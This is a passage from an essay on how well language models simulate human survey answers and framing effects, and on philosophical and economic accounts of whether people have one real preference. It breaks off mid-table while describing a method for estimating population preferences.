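The six models in that study answered without first writing out their reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, some that reason first and some that don't, with 360 Americans on choices between bets. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the bet that paid more on average, however the question was presented. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were less predictable and strongly influenced by which bet came first. Neither group chose much like people did. Across the different versions of the questions, the highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was 0.42.

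The order of the bets affected the conversational models much more than it affected people. The study presented the same bets to both, so this is fairly direct evidence that the models are excessively brittle.

Ge and colleagues also report that changing gains to losses influenced people less than it influenced conversational models. This is surprising given decades of research on framing, but what they measured partly explains it. In one version of a question, people chose between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. In the other, they chose between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. The two versions offer different outcomes, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcomes in two ways.

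To get a high consistency score in the study, a respondent must also switch choices when gains become losses. Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect score, while a model that takes the certain amount both times gets zero. The study also pooled the answers of the 360 people, whose choices between losses were split almost evenly. The score for such a pool can't fall much below half, but a model that always picks the same option can score zero. The result therefore doesn't show that people are less prone than these models to the framing effect in the disease problem.

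Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups. If so, further progress in reasoning may reduce excess brittleness but cause models to miss more context effects, because a model that calculates the expected payoff each time poorly simulates people who don't.

A much larger comparison also found a smaller shift with reasoning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. The models chose B 4.3% of the time when the description stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and 68.8% of the time when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The shift was 76 points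 in responses without visible reasoning and 25 points in responses with it. The two sets of responses may come from different models, so reasoning is not necessarily the cause of the difference.

No people took part, so the 64-point overall shift can't be placed in the table of four results. It might be excess brittleness, or people might shift just as much. The two descriptions are also not quite equivalent. The second doesn't say what happens if the vote is tied, and readers have to infer that those who choose A survive when A wins. People could think about the choice differently because the two versions state different consequences outright.

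### A preference for "no"

Moral dilemmas are a clearer case of a model's answer depending on wording that doesn't affect people in the same way. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models either to give advice or to answer as a person would. Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas.

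Both people and the models showed omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting, but it was stronger in the models. Many people think the difference between causing harm and allowing it matters morally, so the bias isn't purely an effect of wording.

Unlike people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception. A model with this bias can reverse its advice when the question changes from whether to act to whether to refrain from acting, which is excess brittleness. Cheung and colleagues found some evidence that both biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

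Researchers can separate the two biases by asking both versions of a question. Suppose a model's underlying support for acting is s, and its preference for "no" lowers the share of yes answers to either version by n. It then says yes to acting with probability s − n, and yes to refraining with probability 1 − s − n. The two add up to 1 − 2n. If the model says yes to acting 20% of the time and yes to refraining 50% of the time, the total is 70%, so n is 15 points and s is 35%. A researcher who asked only about acting would put the model's support at 20%.

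Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

### Simulators with a persona

Most of these experiments asked the model to choose for itself, without a persona. A model might react differently to a change in a question when the prompt describes a person to simulate.

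Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and gave three models personas based on each participant's political affiliation and some demographic details. Some participants also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on the headline, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The experiment shows whether simulators respond to a change about as strongly as people do, though it didn't test wording, because the label added information.

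The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings (after setting aside variation explained by political affiliation), 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 0.1% in those of Gemma 2, a smaller model. It accounted for 17% in the ratings of the very small Llama 3.2 3B. The label's effect was thus about the right size in GPT-5.2 but far too large in Llama, the weakest model. GPT-5.2 also reproduced most of the gap between people's ratings of headlines that favoured their own side and headlines that favoured the other.

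Some newer experiments are less favourable. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), Weeber, Hinz and colleagues had eleven models and about 500 people per task judge short descriptions of job applicants, tenants, workers and immigrants. When the researchers changed one fact about a person, the models' ratings sometimes moved in the opposite direction to people's. For example, of the immigrants described, people least wanted to be close to those who were unemployed, while the largest Llama model with chat training rated them most favourably. Weeber and colleagues suggest that mentioning a disadvantaged group triggers the socially acceptable answers that models learn in later training. A simulator could react the same way when only one version of a survey question mentions such a group.

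### Which people switch

With simulators of named individuals, researchers can check whether the people who change their answers are the same ones whose simulators change theirs. This is the strictest test, and none of these studies ran it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, provide some indirect evidence. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on participants from the Twin-2K-500 data set, and compared each person's answers with those of a simulator prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The average correlation across people between the simulated and real answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulators given only demographics. The simulators' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation.

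These figures concern the answers themselves, not how they change between versions. A simulator could misjudge how much someone likes a product but still predict that a discount would change their mind. However, simulators this poor at telling people apart seem unlikely to be good at picking out those who respond to a particular wording. Peng and colleagues note that the original simulators for this data set reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. They also list "hyper-rationality" among the distortions in their own simulators, which fits the concern that simulators may miss effects that people show.

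Matching the overall shift is only weak evidence that simulators change their answers when the individuals they simulate do. Suppose a new wording changes the answers of 26% of people and 26% of their simulators. If these changes were unrelated, the person and their simulator would both change in only about 7% of pairs.

People sometimes change their answers by chance, so even a perfect simulator could not predict every switch. In the invented group of 100 people, about 30 answer the two wordings differently, ten because of the wording and about 20 by chance. A simulator that correctly identified the ten would seem to miss two-thirds of the people who switched. A fair test would check whether the simulators' switches predict the changes beyond those that occur when people answer the same version twice.

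### Telling a real difference from an accident of phrasing

Even without human data, researchers can check whether a simulated shift comes from the intended change to a question or from incidental features of the sentences. Helm and Priebe developed a statistical test for this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (May 2026).

Their example is a simulated market survey in which a hundred invented shoppers read a customer's remark about wanting to buy sneakers or boots and say whether they would be interested in the product too. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the sneaker remark and 25 of the boot remark, and tested them on ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families.

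To see how often ordinary tests give false alarms, the researchers divided the sneaker remarks into two sets and compared them. There was no real difference between the sets, so a test at the usual 5% level should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each set, gave one 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and runs. The only exception was a tiny model that always said yes.

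The sign test fails because it treats the 50 shoppers as independent. They all share one language model, so if that model happens to respond well to the word "trainers", many of them will shift in the same direction. Adding more shoppers makes the mistake worse, because the test then counts the model's chance response to a word as agreement among even more people.

Helm and Priebe therefore treat the paraphrase, not the shopper, as the unit of analysis. For a survey question with two versions, their test works as follows:

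1. Write several paraphrases of each version and pair them up.
2. For each pair, calculate the difference between the two versions' percentages across all personas, and then average these differences over the pairs.
3. Reverse the sign of some of the differences at random, as if the two versions had swapped labels, and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

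Suppose six pairs of paraphrases give differences of 12, 9, 15, 4, 8 and 11 points. The signs can be assigned in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and only two (all positive or all negative) give an average as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 3%. If one pair had instead given −20 points, the average would be much smaller, and many other sign assignments would give an average at least as far from zero.

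In the comparison of sneakers with sneakers, this test gave false alarms at most 8% of the time and usually about 5%. Helm and Priebe found that writing more paraphrases was a better use of a fixed budget than adding personas or repeating the same prompts. They recommend always using more than one paraphrase, but an exact test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. With five pairs there are only 32 sign combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%, no matter how many personas take part.

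A significant result shows that a difference holds across paraphrases for one model, but not that people, or even another model, would react the same way. For example, the eight-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size favoured boots. The test can still help identify excess brittleness. If a simulator shows a consistent difference between two sets of paraphrases, and a large split ballot finds none in people, the result is unlikely to be due to chance or one odd sentence.

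### Psychology, memory or tokens

A model may shift in the same direction as people for at least three reasons. It may have learned from human writing how people tend to react, it may have memorised descriptions of famous experiments, or it may be reacting to particular letters, positions or words in a way that happens to match the human shift.

The last explanation probably accounts for some of the results with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, where the meaning of an answer and its letter changed together. It also fits Kang's question-order experiment, in which swapping the letters often changed the outcome. It can't account for the gain-loss gaps in the November 2026 study, because the safe option was equally likely to be A or B. Those gaps could still be a reaction to particular words, such as "die" or "lost".

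Memorisation is harder to rule out. The disease problem has appeared in textbooks and articles for more than 40 years, and all four of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios keep its structure and numbers, so a model could recognise it even when it concerns municipal equipment. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the version closest to the famous one. Without the outbreak, the gap was between 0 and 3 points. The models may have recognised the problem, or they may react more strongly to deaths than to lost money or trees, but the study tested neither explanation.

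Reproducing published experiments is also limited evidence that a model can predict new ones, because the model may have been trained on the published results. Hoq and Weninger cite work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. Cui and colleagues also found that models sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none, which training on those studies would not explain.

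A model that has memorised the disease problem might reproduce the textbook result and so look more human, or it might identify the problem as a framing test and choose consistently under both wordings. The absence of a framing effect therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the experiment.

The case that models have learned human psychology is strongest where they react correctly to material that is not a textbook example. In the headline experiment, Hoq and Weninger compared changes in ratings across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with the changes in people's at 0.86. But even the small Llama model reached 0.72, so much of the correlation probably comes from understanding that "Accurate" should raise a rating and "Inaccurate" should lower it, which requires an ability to read but little knowledge of human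 psychology.

Models have probably learned the direction of some common human reactions, but the size of the shift depends largely on how decisively they answer and on the details of the prompt. For someone running a survey, whether this knowledge extends to new questions matters more than where it came from. Researchers could test this by giving models unpublished scenarios with different numbers and a different structure, and collecting human answers at the same time.

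They could also include changes that removed the effect in some human experiments, such as adding "exactly" to the certain option. A model that had learned why people respond to the frame should not show the effect in new scenarios with the same changes. If it had only learned to associate "saved" with the safe option and "die" with the gamble, its answers would probably still shift.

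## Whether a person has one real answer

A change in someone's answers is a mistake only if there was a right answer. An imaginary respondent, Ruth, would refuse to admit communist reporters if asked about them first, but would admit them if she had just been asked about American reporters in Russia. In the disease problem, she chooses the certain programme when the options are described in lives saved and the gamble when they are described in deaths. By the split-ballot formula, at least 36% of Americans in 1948 would have answered the reporter question as Ruth does, and at least half of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have made both her choices in the disease problem.

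Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about what someone like Ruth really thinks. She may have a preference that some versions of a question distort, or she may have none until someone asks. She may have a different answer for each context, or the two versions may be different questions. Her real answer may also be whatever she would say after thinking it through.

### A stable preference with error on top

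Achen's theory holds that people have stable attitudes and that their survey answers vary because the questions are vague. It attributes the fairly steady average of those answers to a lasting preference, much as someone whose thermometer gives different readings in the same room would conclude that the thermometer is faulty, not that the room has no temperature.

Random error can't explain the reporter result, because it would affect both halves of the sample alike. Someone who holds this view has to add that at least one version pushes people in a particular direction. If T is the true level of support, and b1 and b2 are the biases of the two versions, then

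0.37 = T + b1

0.73 = T + b2

Subtracting one from the other gives b2 − b1 = 0.36, which is consistent with any value of T. If T is 37%, asking about American reporters first inflated support, and if T is 73%, asking about communist reporters first pushed support below people's real opinions. The 72% and 22% in the disease problem don't determine T either.

An outside standard can sometimes show which version is biased. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell an identical product at different prices. It is safe to assume that customers want to pay less, so those who pick the more expensive tariff have made a mistake.

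They contrast this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The reporter question is more like the mug experiment than the energy tariff, since people have no agreed standard for how many foreign reporters Ruth should want.

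### Nothing there until someone asks

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared theories of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as they are, and another calls them as he sees them. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler thought the research on preference reversals best supported the third view, that people form their preferences when asked for them.

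Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein also took preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, as evidence that people construct their preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden note in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased, and that the two tasks seem to use different mental operations. If there is no reason to trust one task over the other as a measure of the person's preference, perhaps the person had no preference between the bets until they did one of the tasks.

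Some psychologists extend this to attitudes in general. Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges, whom Zaller and Feldman cite, describe attitudes as "temporary constructs" that people make from a large and conflicting store of ideas. Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people improvise their beliefs and desires from moment to moment and have no real ones hidden underneath. He argues that people are consistent because they follow precedent, drawing on earlier improvisations to make each new one.

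However, people can work out an answer on the spot even when the answer was fixed beforehand. Few people have a stored answer to 17 × 24, but the answer was 408 before they started calculating. Ruth has probably never considered whether she would rather save 300 of the 600 people for certain or only 200, but she will say 300 at once because she already wants fewer people to die.

Someone who thinks people construct their answers can reply that the rules of multiplication determine the product, while no such rules determine how Ruth should weigh fairness against her distrust of communists. This reply is good for the reporter question, where the same concerns could support either answer, but weak for the choice between saving 300 people and saving 200. Evidence that people construct their answers therefore does not by itself show that they had no preference. We also need a reason to think that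 their existing concerns left the answer open.

### One answer for each context

An opinion might be a disposition, consisting of how a person would answer across many contexts. Fragility is also a disposition. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility concerns what would happen in various circumstances. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related account of belief, in which someone with a mixed pattern of dispositions may neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it.

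On this view, we can describe Ruth's opinion without choosing between her answers. She would admit communist reporters when she has American reporters in mind, but not otherwise. The question about communists has no neutral version, because even when it comes first, people have already heard that day's news. The psychologist Abraham Tesser wrote in 1978 that a person has any number of attitudes towards an object, depending on how they are thinking about it at the time.

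One difficulty is that a person's dispositions include their mistakes. Someone might reliably misread a question with a double negative and give the wrong answer, but nobody would count that answer as part of their opinion. A defender of this view can exclude such cases by separating contexts that bring reasons to mind from contexts that cause slips. But that requires a standard of good reasoning, so the pattern of answers is no longer enough by itself to determine the person's opinion.

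The government has to either admit the reporters or refuse them. In a referendum, Ruth would have one vote. The dispositional view easily accounts for that vote, because a ballot has its own wording and setting, and she has an answer in that context. But it doesn't help the official writing the ballot work out which wording would let Ruth express her opinion.

### Two questions that only look alike

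Ruth may have answered two different questions, in which case she hasn't contradicted herself. Consistency requires the same answer to the same question, and whether two questions are the same depends on how we describe them. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory can't take for granted which things are the same. Infante and colleagues apply this to Joe, an imaginary cafeteria customer who picks cake or an apple, whichever is at the front of the counter. Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". If so, he can choose that cake and still choose the apple when it is at the front, without contradicting himself.

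In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the general rule that people must treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, similarly sees framing effects as a sign that human judgment is adaptive, not simply as evidence of irrationality.

This explanation is somewhat plausible for the reporter question. After the question about American reporters, Ruth may take the next one to mean "Should we admit theirs on the terms we want for ours?" She could reasonably say yes to that and no to admitting them with nothing in return. But the order effect persisted when more than a dozen other questions separated the two, and by then people were probably less likely to hear the two as parts of one question.

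In the disease problem, reading "200" as "at least 200" probably explains only part of the effect. For readers who take it to mean exactly 200, the programmes have the same consequences in both versions.

The argument also needs a limit, because if every difference between two versions of a question made them different questions, nobody could ever be inconsistent. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome suggested that two outcomes count as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) gives examples on either side of such a line. A restaurant's decor can be part of what a diner enjoys about the meal, but pictures of nature on an estate agent's wall don't change the flat a client is considering.

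By this test, the expectation of equal treatment can change the reporter question, but replacing "saved" with "die" doesn't change the disease problem. But the test depends on judging which reasons are good, and people who disagree about framing often disagree about that.

### Valuing one thing in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that people can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know both descriptions fit it. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, for example, the Greek fleet can't sail for lack of wind. A prophet tells King Agamemnon that the goddess Artemis will let the fleet sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter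 are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If F1(o) and F2(o) are one outcome under two descriptions, and A is an alternative, the person prefers

F1(o) to A, and A to F2(o)

In an ordinary cycle, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever they choose, they would rather have another option. Bermúdez denies that Agamemnon is in that position, because in his view people prefer outcomes under particular descriptions, not outcomes in themselves. A complicated situation has several sides, and different descriptions of it bring out different emotional responses. He concludes that if it is rational to respond to such a situation in more than one way, quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational.

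The argument fits Ruth's answers about reporters. She may know that admitting communist reporters would both treat them fairly and help a hostile government, but she may value admitting them differently depending on which description she has in mind.

Bermúdez's argument is less suited to the disease problem, and he doesn't intend it as a defence of the usual responses there. He notes that people typically fail to see that the two versions are equivalent and back down when someone points it out. Kahneman and Tversky's participants still felt drawn to both responses, but their wish to be consistent suggests they didn't regard both as reasonable.

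In published replies to Bermúdez, some commentators thought the theory was more elaborate than it needed to be, because ordinary framing effects can be rational when a speaker's choice of words conveys information. Others argued that people in Agamemnon's position have incomplete preferences, because they haven't resolved a conflict between their values. On this account, a theory of rationality should explain how to reconcile those values. Most formal models of choice don't explain this, because they assume that preferences are already complete.

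Another reply raised the question of whether people choose their frames rationally, given how much their surroundings limit the choice. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to surveys, because Agamemnon considers his act under both descriptions, while Ruth may have thought only of the one that the interviewer's question order suggested. Even if both of Agamemnon's valuations are reasonable, he still has to decide whether to kill his daughter.

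### What the person would say on reflection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant to how much they value the options. On that definition, Ruth's quick replies may not express her preferences, and her real answer would be the one she would give with enough information, time and attention.

Many economists rely on a similar idea. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to steer people towards options that would make them better off "as judged by themselves". When people's choices are inconsistent, the economist assumes that limited attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control caused an error, and tries to work out what they would have chosen without those limits. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and object that removing the limits may not remove the inconsistency.

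To show why, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory, all available information and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give. But no known rule of reasoning determines how much pleasure is worth giving up for better health. If his values don't settle the question either, he breaks no rule by taking whichever item is at the front, as Joe does. So even a perfect reasoner's choice may depend on context.

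Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect the method to produce a single answer are treating people as if each had an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell that gets in its way. They don't suggest that economists literally believe this. They object that the method works only if people have the capacity for such consistent preferences, and that psychology offers no evidence for it.

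The statistician Leonard Savage once tried to correct his preferences by thinking them over. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice.

Savage redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, so he ignored them. With the remaining 11 tickets, he faced the same choice in both pairs, between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money and concluded that his original preference in the second pair had been an error.

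Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only found another version of the problem in which he trusted his reaction more. That is a sensible way to become consistent, but it doesn't show that the preference he kept was correct. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and revise that preference instead.

Ruth faces the same difficulty. She could become consistent by admitting both groups of reporters or by refusing both. She can't settle the disease problem by calculation either, since each programme saves 200 people on average.

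Hausman denies that defenders of preference purification need to assume an inner rational agent. He argues that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer from what matters most to him as a flesh-and-blood person that he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe regrets buying cake when he is in front of the mirror, but when he was hungry in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which regret represents his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on where he is.

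Lukas Beck offered a different defence in 2023. He takes Joe's purified preferences to be those of the person most like Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together. This doesn't require any hidden reasoning in the real Joe. But two coherent versions of Joe may be equally similar to him, one who gives up the cake and one who stops trying to be healthy. Beck would use general knowledge about what is good for people to choose between them.

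This could be a sensible way to decide what the cafeteria should put at the front, but it doesn't show what Joe preferred all along, because the deciding evidence isn't about him. It would be even less useful for finding out Ruth's opinion on foreign reporters, which has little to do with her own welfare.

Hausman's position remains plausible for some choices. If Joe avoids cake in almost every setting, and regrets eating it even while he does, we have good evidence that he prefers fruit. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning can leave some pairs of options unranked, so on his account a person may have no real answer to some questions.

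### No answer to this question, or no answers at all

A person can have real preferences without having a real answer to every question. Thoma describes people as "fuzzy", meaning that their desires are vague or that they haven't settled how to weigh them against each other. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people ought to have precise and consistent preferences. But it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that a fuzzy person already has a precise preference for someone else to discover, since they may have several equally acceptable ways to make up their mind.

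One of Thoma's examples is choosing a flat, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose Ruth can choose between a 40-square-metre flat ten minutes from work and a larger one thirty minutes away. She feels that each extra minute of travel needs between half and one extra square metre to make up for it. For twenty extra minutes, that comes to between 10 and 20 square metres. She therefore prefers the nearer flat if the distant one is smaller than 50 square metres, and the distant one if it is larger than 60. If it is between 50 and 60, her preferences don't determine which flat is better.

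Having fuzzy preferences differs from being indifferent. If Ruth were exactly indifferent between the flats when the distant one had 55 square metres, she would prefer the distant one if it had 56, but if her preferences are fuzzy, she may be just as undecided at 56 as at 55.

A researcher can treat the disease problem in the same way by varying how many people the certain programme saves. If it saved only ten, Ruth might choose the gamble however the researcher described it, and if it saved 500, she might always choose certainty. For some numbers in between, her values may not determine her choice, and 200 may be one of them. If so, framing should have a large effect near 200 and little effect near 10 or 500, and raising the number from 200 to 201 should still leave her undecided.

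Ruth may also have a firm view about how her answers should fit together without having a firm view on either question. For example, she may be sure that both countries should follow the same rule, but undecided whether that rule should admit foreign reporters. She would then want equal treatment, but it would be neither true nor false that she wants communist reporters admitted.

An indeterminate answer also differs from a context-relative one. Suppose we could ask four people the reporter question many times and erase their memory after each answer. These figures are invented too.

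| Person | Yes when asked first | Yes after the American question | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 98% | One settled answer |
| B | 3% | 96% | A settled answer in each context |
| C | 50% | 50% | No settled answer in either context |
| D | 35% | 70% | A weak leaning that depends on the context |

"It depends on what came before" would be an informative description of B's opinion, but a misleading one of C's, because C is equally undecided in both contexts.

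The percentages alone can't confirm these interpretations, because misreading a question can produce the same figures as being undecided. C's answers might also depend on moods or news that the researchers didn't record, in which case C would be more like B. Someone with no preference could also look like A by always choosing the first option.

### Convictions, leanings and new questions

The theory that people have stable preferences but report them with some error works best for strong convictions that point one way. Someone who has campaigned for press freedom for years will probably say yes to admitting communist reporters, whichever order the questions come in. If they once say no, they may well have misheard, and they will want to correct the answer when someone reads it back. It is reasonable to call that answer a mistake because the person would agree.

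Strong feelings can conflict, however. Agamemnon is deeply committed both to his daughter and to his fleet, and more reflection might only make the conflict clearer to him. A person with convictions like these could care intensely about an issue and still have no overall answer.

People with weaker and more mixed views often have no single answer either. Zaller and Feldman describe Vincent Sartori, one of 28 people whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed for a book published in 1981. Sartori couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee people an income. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. A survey might record him as a supporter one month and an opponent the next. Either result would leave out his conflicting feelings, which were the most stable part of his opinion. If he usually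 gave the same answer, it would be fair to say he leaned that way, but not that his other answers were errors.

The case that people construct their answers when asked is strongest for questions they have never considered. Few of the students who first read the disease problem can have already had a preference between its two programmes. Even so, their answers drew on things they already cared about, such as saving lives and avoiding risk. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found something similar in 1980 when they asked about a policy proposal so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of it. Some respondents guessed what general issue it concerned and gave their opinion on that, so their answers weren't random.

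These verdicts apply to a particular person and question, not to a whole topic. Ruth had never considered the question she was asked, but a reporter in 1948 might have had a lifelong conviction about it. Similarly, a doctor might have thought for years about choices like those in the disease problem.

### Answers that were never reports

*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) treats surveys as conversations, which challenges our assumption so far that Ruth is trying to say what she thinks. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory that people use words to do things as well as to describe them, which is known as the theory of speech acts. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Austin distinguished between the words a person says, what the person means to do by saying them, and the effects. A respondent who ticks "yes" may mean to report what they think, but they may also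 mean to show loyalty, protest or make a joke.

The clearest examples concern facts that researchers can check. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans said in a survey that they had voted in person, although official records showed that they had voted by mail. In other surveys, some people claim to have voted when they hadn't, and this is more common among groups that usually vote, such as college graduates. Many of them probably want to look like good citizens. Respondents who find a question ridiculous sometimes give a ridiculous answer on purpose, which makes conspiracy theories seem more popular than they are.

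Most of these people presumably know how they voted. An answer that changes with the context therefore doesn't always mean that the person is unsure, because they may believe the same thing throughout and use the answers for different purposes.

Partisan answers are harder to interpret. One explanation is cheerleading, in which people know the truth but give the answer that supports their party. Another is congenial inference, in which a reminder of their party leads people to work out an answer that favours it and sincerely believe it. Only cheerleaders are hiding a belief. People who make a congenial inference construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, so it is unclear whether they already had a belief before they were asked.

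Ruth may have said yes after the American question to show the interviewer that she is fair-minded. Her private answer might then be no in both orders. Someone who said no in 1948 might likewise have wanted to appear patriotic while privately seeing no harm in foreign reporters. This explanation fits the disease problem less well, because it is hard to see what students would signal by preferring a gamble in one version and a certain outcome in the other.

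A natural objection is that most people answer surveys quickly and without any strategy. *How We Do Things with Surveys* replies that ordinary speech acts don't need a strategy either, since people greet each other without planning to. That is true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if every answer counts as an act whatever the person had in mind, no answer could be evidence against the theory.

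A narrower version is easier to test because it predicts that people's answers will change with the kind of answer they think is wanted. The paper suggests asking separately what people personally believe about immigration levels, what position they would publicly defend, what people like them think, and how they would vote. Someone can answer these questions differently without being confused or inconsistent. For example, Ruth could privately want to keep communist reporters out but publicly defend letting them in, and report both positions truthfully.

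## Ways to settle on one answer when answers conflict

An official writing a ballot, or a system acting for a user, may need to settle on one answer when a person has given two that conflict. Economists have developed most of the methods for doing this. Each method depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the conflicting answers.

### Keeping the choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that never overrules a person's choices. It works as follows:

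1. List the options, and the contexts in which the person might choose between them. A context includes anything that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as which option is the default.
2. Remove any context that there is good reason to distrust.
3. Rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y in the remaining contexts when x is available. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y, leave the two unranked.

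Suppose a student would pay up to $20 for a keyboard after seeing a low number, up to $50 after a high one, and amounts in between after other numbers. The rule ranks buying the keyboard above not buying it if the price is $15, and below not buying it if the price is $60. Between $20 and $50, it doesn't rank the two options. It also doesn't rank Ruth's answers about reporters, or her choices in the disease problem when the certain programme saves 200 people.

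The rule's rankings never form a cycle, even when a person's choices do. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a when offered two options at a time, but picks a when offered all three. The rule ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that no other rule that respects every choice can rank more pairs.

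To apply the rule, a researcher has to separate the options from the context. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour is part of the option because the car is red whoever chooses it, while a number the buyer has just seen is part of the context. By this test, whether Russia admits American reporters is part of the policy Ruth is judging, but whether the interviewer has just mentioned those reporters is context.

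The rule's main weakness is that a single contrary choice removes a ranking, so adding contexts can only make the rule less decisive. Random variation in answers makes this worse. Someone who says yes 97% of the time, whatever the context, has a 78% chance of saying no at least once if asked 50 times. A researcher therefore has to decide, without guidance from the rule, how many contrary answers to attribute to chance.

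Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a similar rule for AI systems whose actions may change what a person wants. The rule, called ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. If those preferences conflict enough, doing nothing may be the only plan that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in practice. This is a more serious problem for a system than for an economist, who can leave two options unranked, because inaction has consequences. For example, a government that puts off deciding whether to admit communist reporters keeps them out in the meantime.

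### Learning from the people who don't switch

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, estimate what a population prefers when each person has answered only one version of a question. The method starts from four assumptions:

- The version of the question doesn't change what people really prefer.
- Chance determines who gets which version.
- People who would give the same answer to both versions really prefer that answer.
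- Nobody moves against the frame. If one version raises the total number of yes answers, it doesn't turn anyone's yes into a no.

If nobody moves against the frame, 37% of people in the reporter experiment would say yes in both orders, 27% would say no in both and 36% would switch. Among the 64% who answer consistently, the share in favour is

37 / (37 + 27) ≈ 58%

This figure doesn't cover the switchers. If s is the share of switchers who really favour admitting the reporters, the share of the whole population in favour is 0.37 + 0.36s.

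| Switchers who favour yes | Everyone who favours yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 25% | 46% |
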